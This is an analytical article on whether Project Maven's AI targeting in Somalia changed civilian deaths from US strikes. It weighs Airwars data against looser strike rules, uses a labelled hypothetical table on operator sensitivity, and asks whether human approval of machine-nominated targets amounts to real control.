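In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses December 2017 as the dividing line because Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives that as the month when Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces. The analysis covers strikes attributed to US forces in the two years on either side. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, except for the last row, which is calculated.

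| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, roughly 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

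The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

Several other things changed in the same period. In 2016 the Obama administration widened the authority for strikes in Somalia to protect American and African troops, according to The War Horse. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The Intercept (2020) notes that the White House would not confirm this. Bot Mutiny lists two more changes named in the article: officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

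The effects of these changes are hard to separate from Maven's because the looser rules came about nine months before the software. They applied during more than a third of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. Splitting the data at March 2017 as well as December would help a little, but it would leave even fewer strikes in each group.

It is also unknown which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely says and its own records may not always show it. Airwars recounts that after US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets. But *‘We want to use it for everything’* (The Independent, 2026) reports that when journalists asked about one civilian death in those strikes, the command said it "did not know" whether AI had played a part.

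Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and concedes that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role from the available cases. The figures weaken the claim that the software made strikes safer overall, but it may still have prevented some mistakes while looser rules led to more deaths.

Even a large rise in harm, known with certainty, would not show whether operators had become worse at spotting invalid targets. In this invented example, half of the strikes on invalid targets harm civilians. Each of the four changes raises the share of all strikes that harm civilians from 14 to about 20 percent.

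| | π | H | d′ | Invalid share of strikes | Strikes on valid targets that harm civilians | All strikes that harm civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 0.67 | 2.8 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Looser rules on bystanders | 25% | 0.67 | 2.8 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| Worse nominations | 50% | 0.67 | 2.8 | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Stricter test for rejecting | 25% | 0.05 | 2.8 | 24% | 10% | 20% |
| Operators reject at random | 25% | 0.01 | 0 | 25% | 10% | 20% |

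Sensitivity falls only in the last row. The 2017 rules point to the first change, and pressure for more strikes might cause either of the next two. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know which targets were invalid, including those operators rejected.

Repeating the comparison for the present campaign would be even harder, because outside monitors would have to supply all the figures. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

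### Does approval amount to control?

At the September 2026 hearing in Washington that Oliverio reported, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets, in which case human approval may not amount to control. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who had said during the war that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply rely on the machine.

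Whether analysts can authenticate targets as fast as software nominates them depends partly on staffing and preparation. If it takes half an hour to compare a fixed site with current imagery, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which 63 analysts could do in one eight-hour day. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, so it could have checked most of the fixed sites before the first strike. For targets that turn up during the fighting, a faster system leaves less time to check each one, unless the military adds analysts as fast as the software adds nominations.

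Minab also suggests that control can fail for reasons other than speed. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019, seven years before the strike, correctly recognised an invalid target but had no means of taking it off the list. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings could have delayed the strike but didn't ask for the evidence that would have given them a reason to. Cooper's statement that humans make the final decisions is consistent with both failures. Central Command could give better evidence of human control by publishing how many nominations its staff questioned before 28 February, and how many of those it struck anyway.
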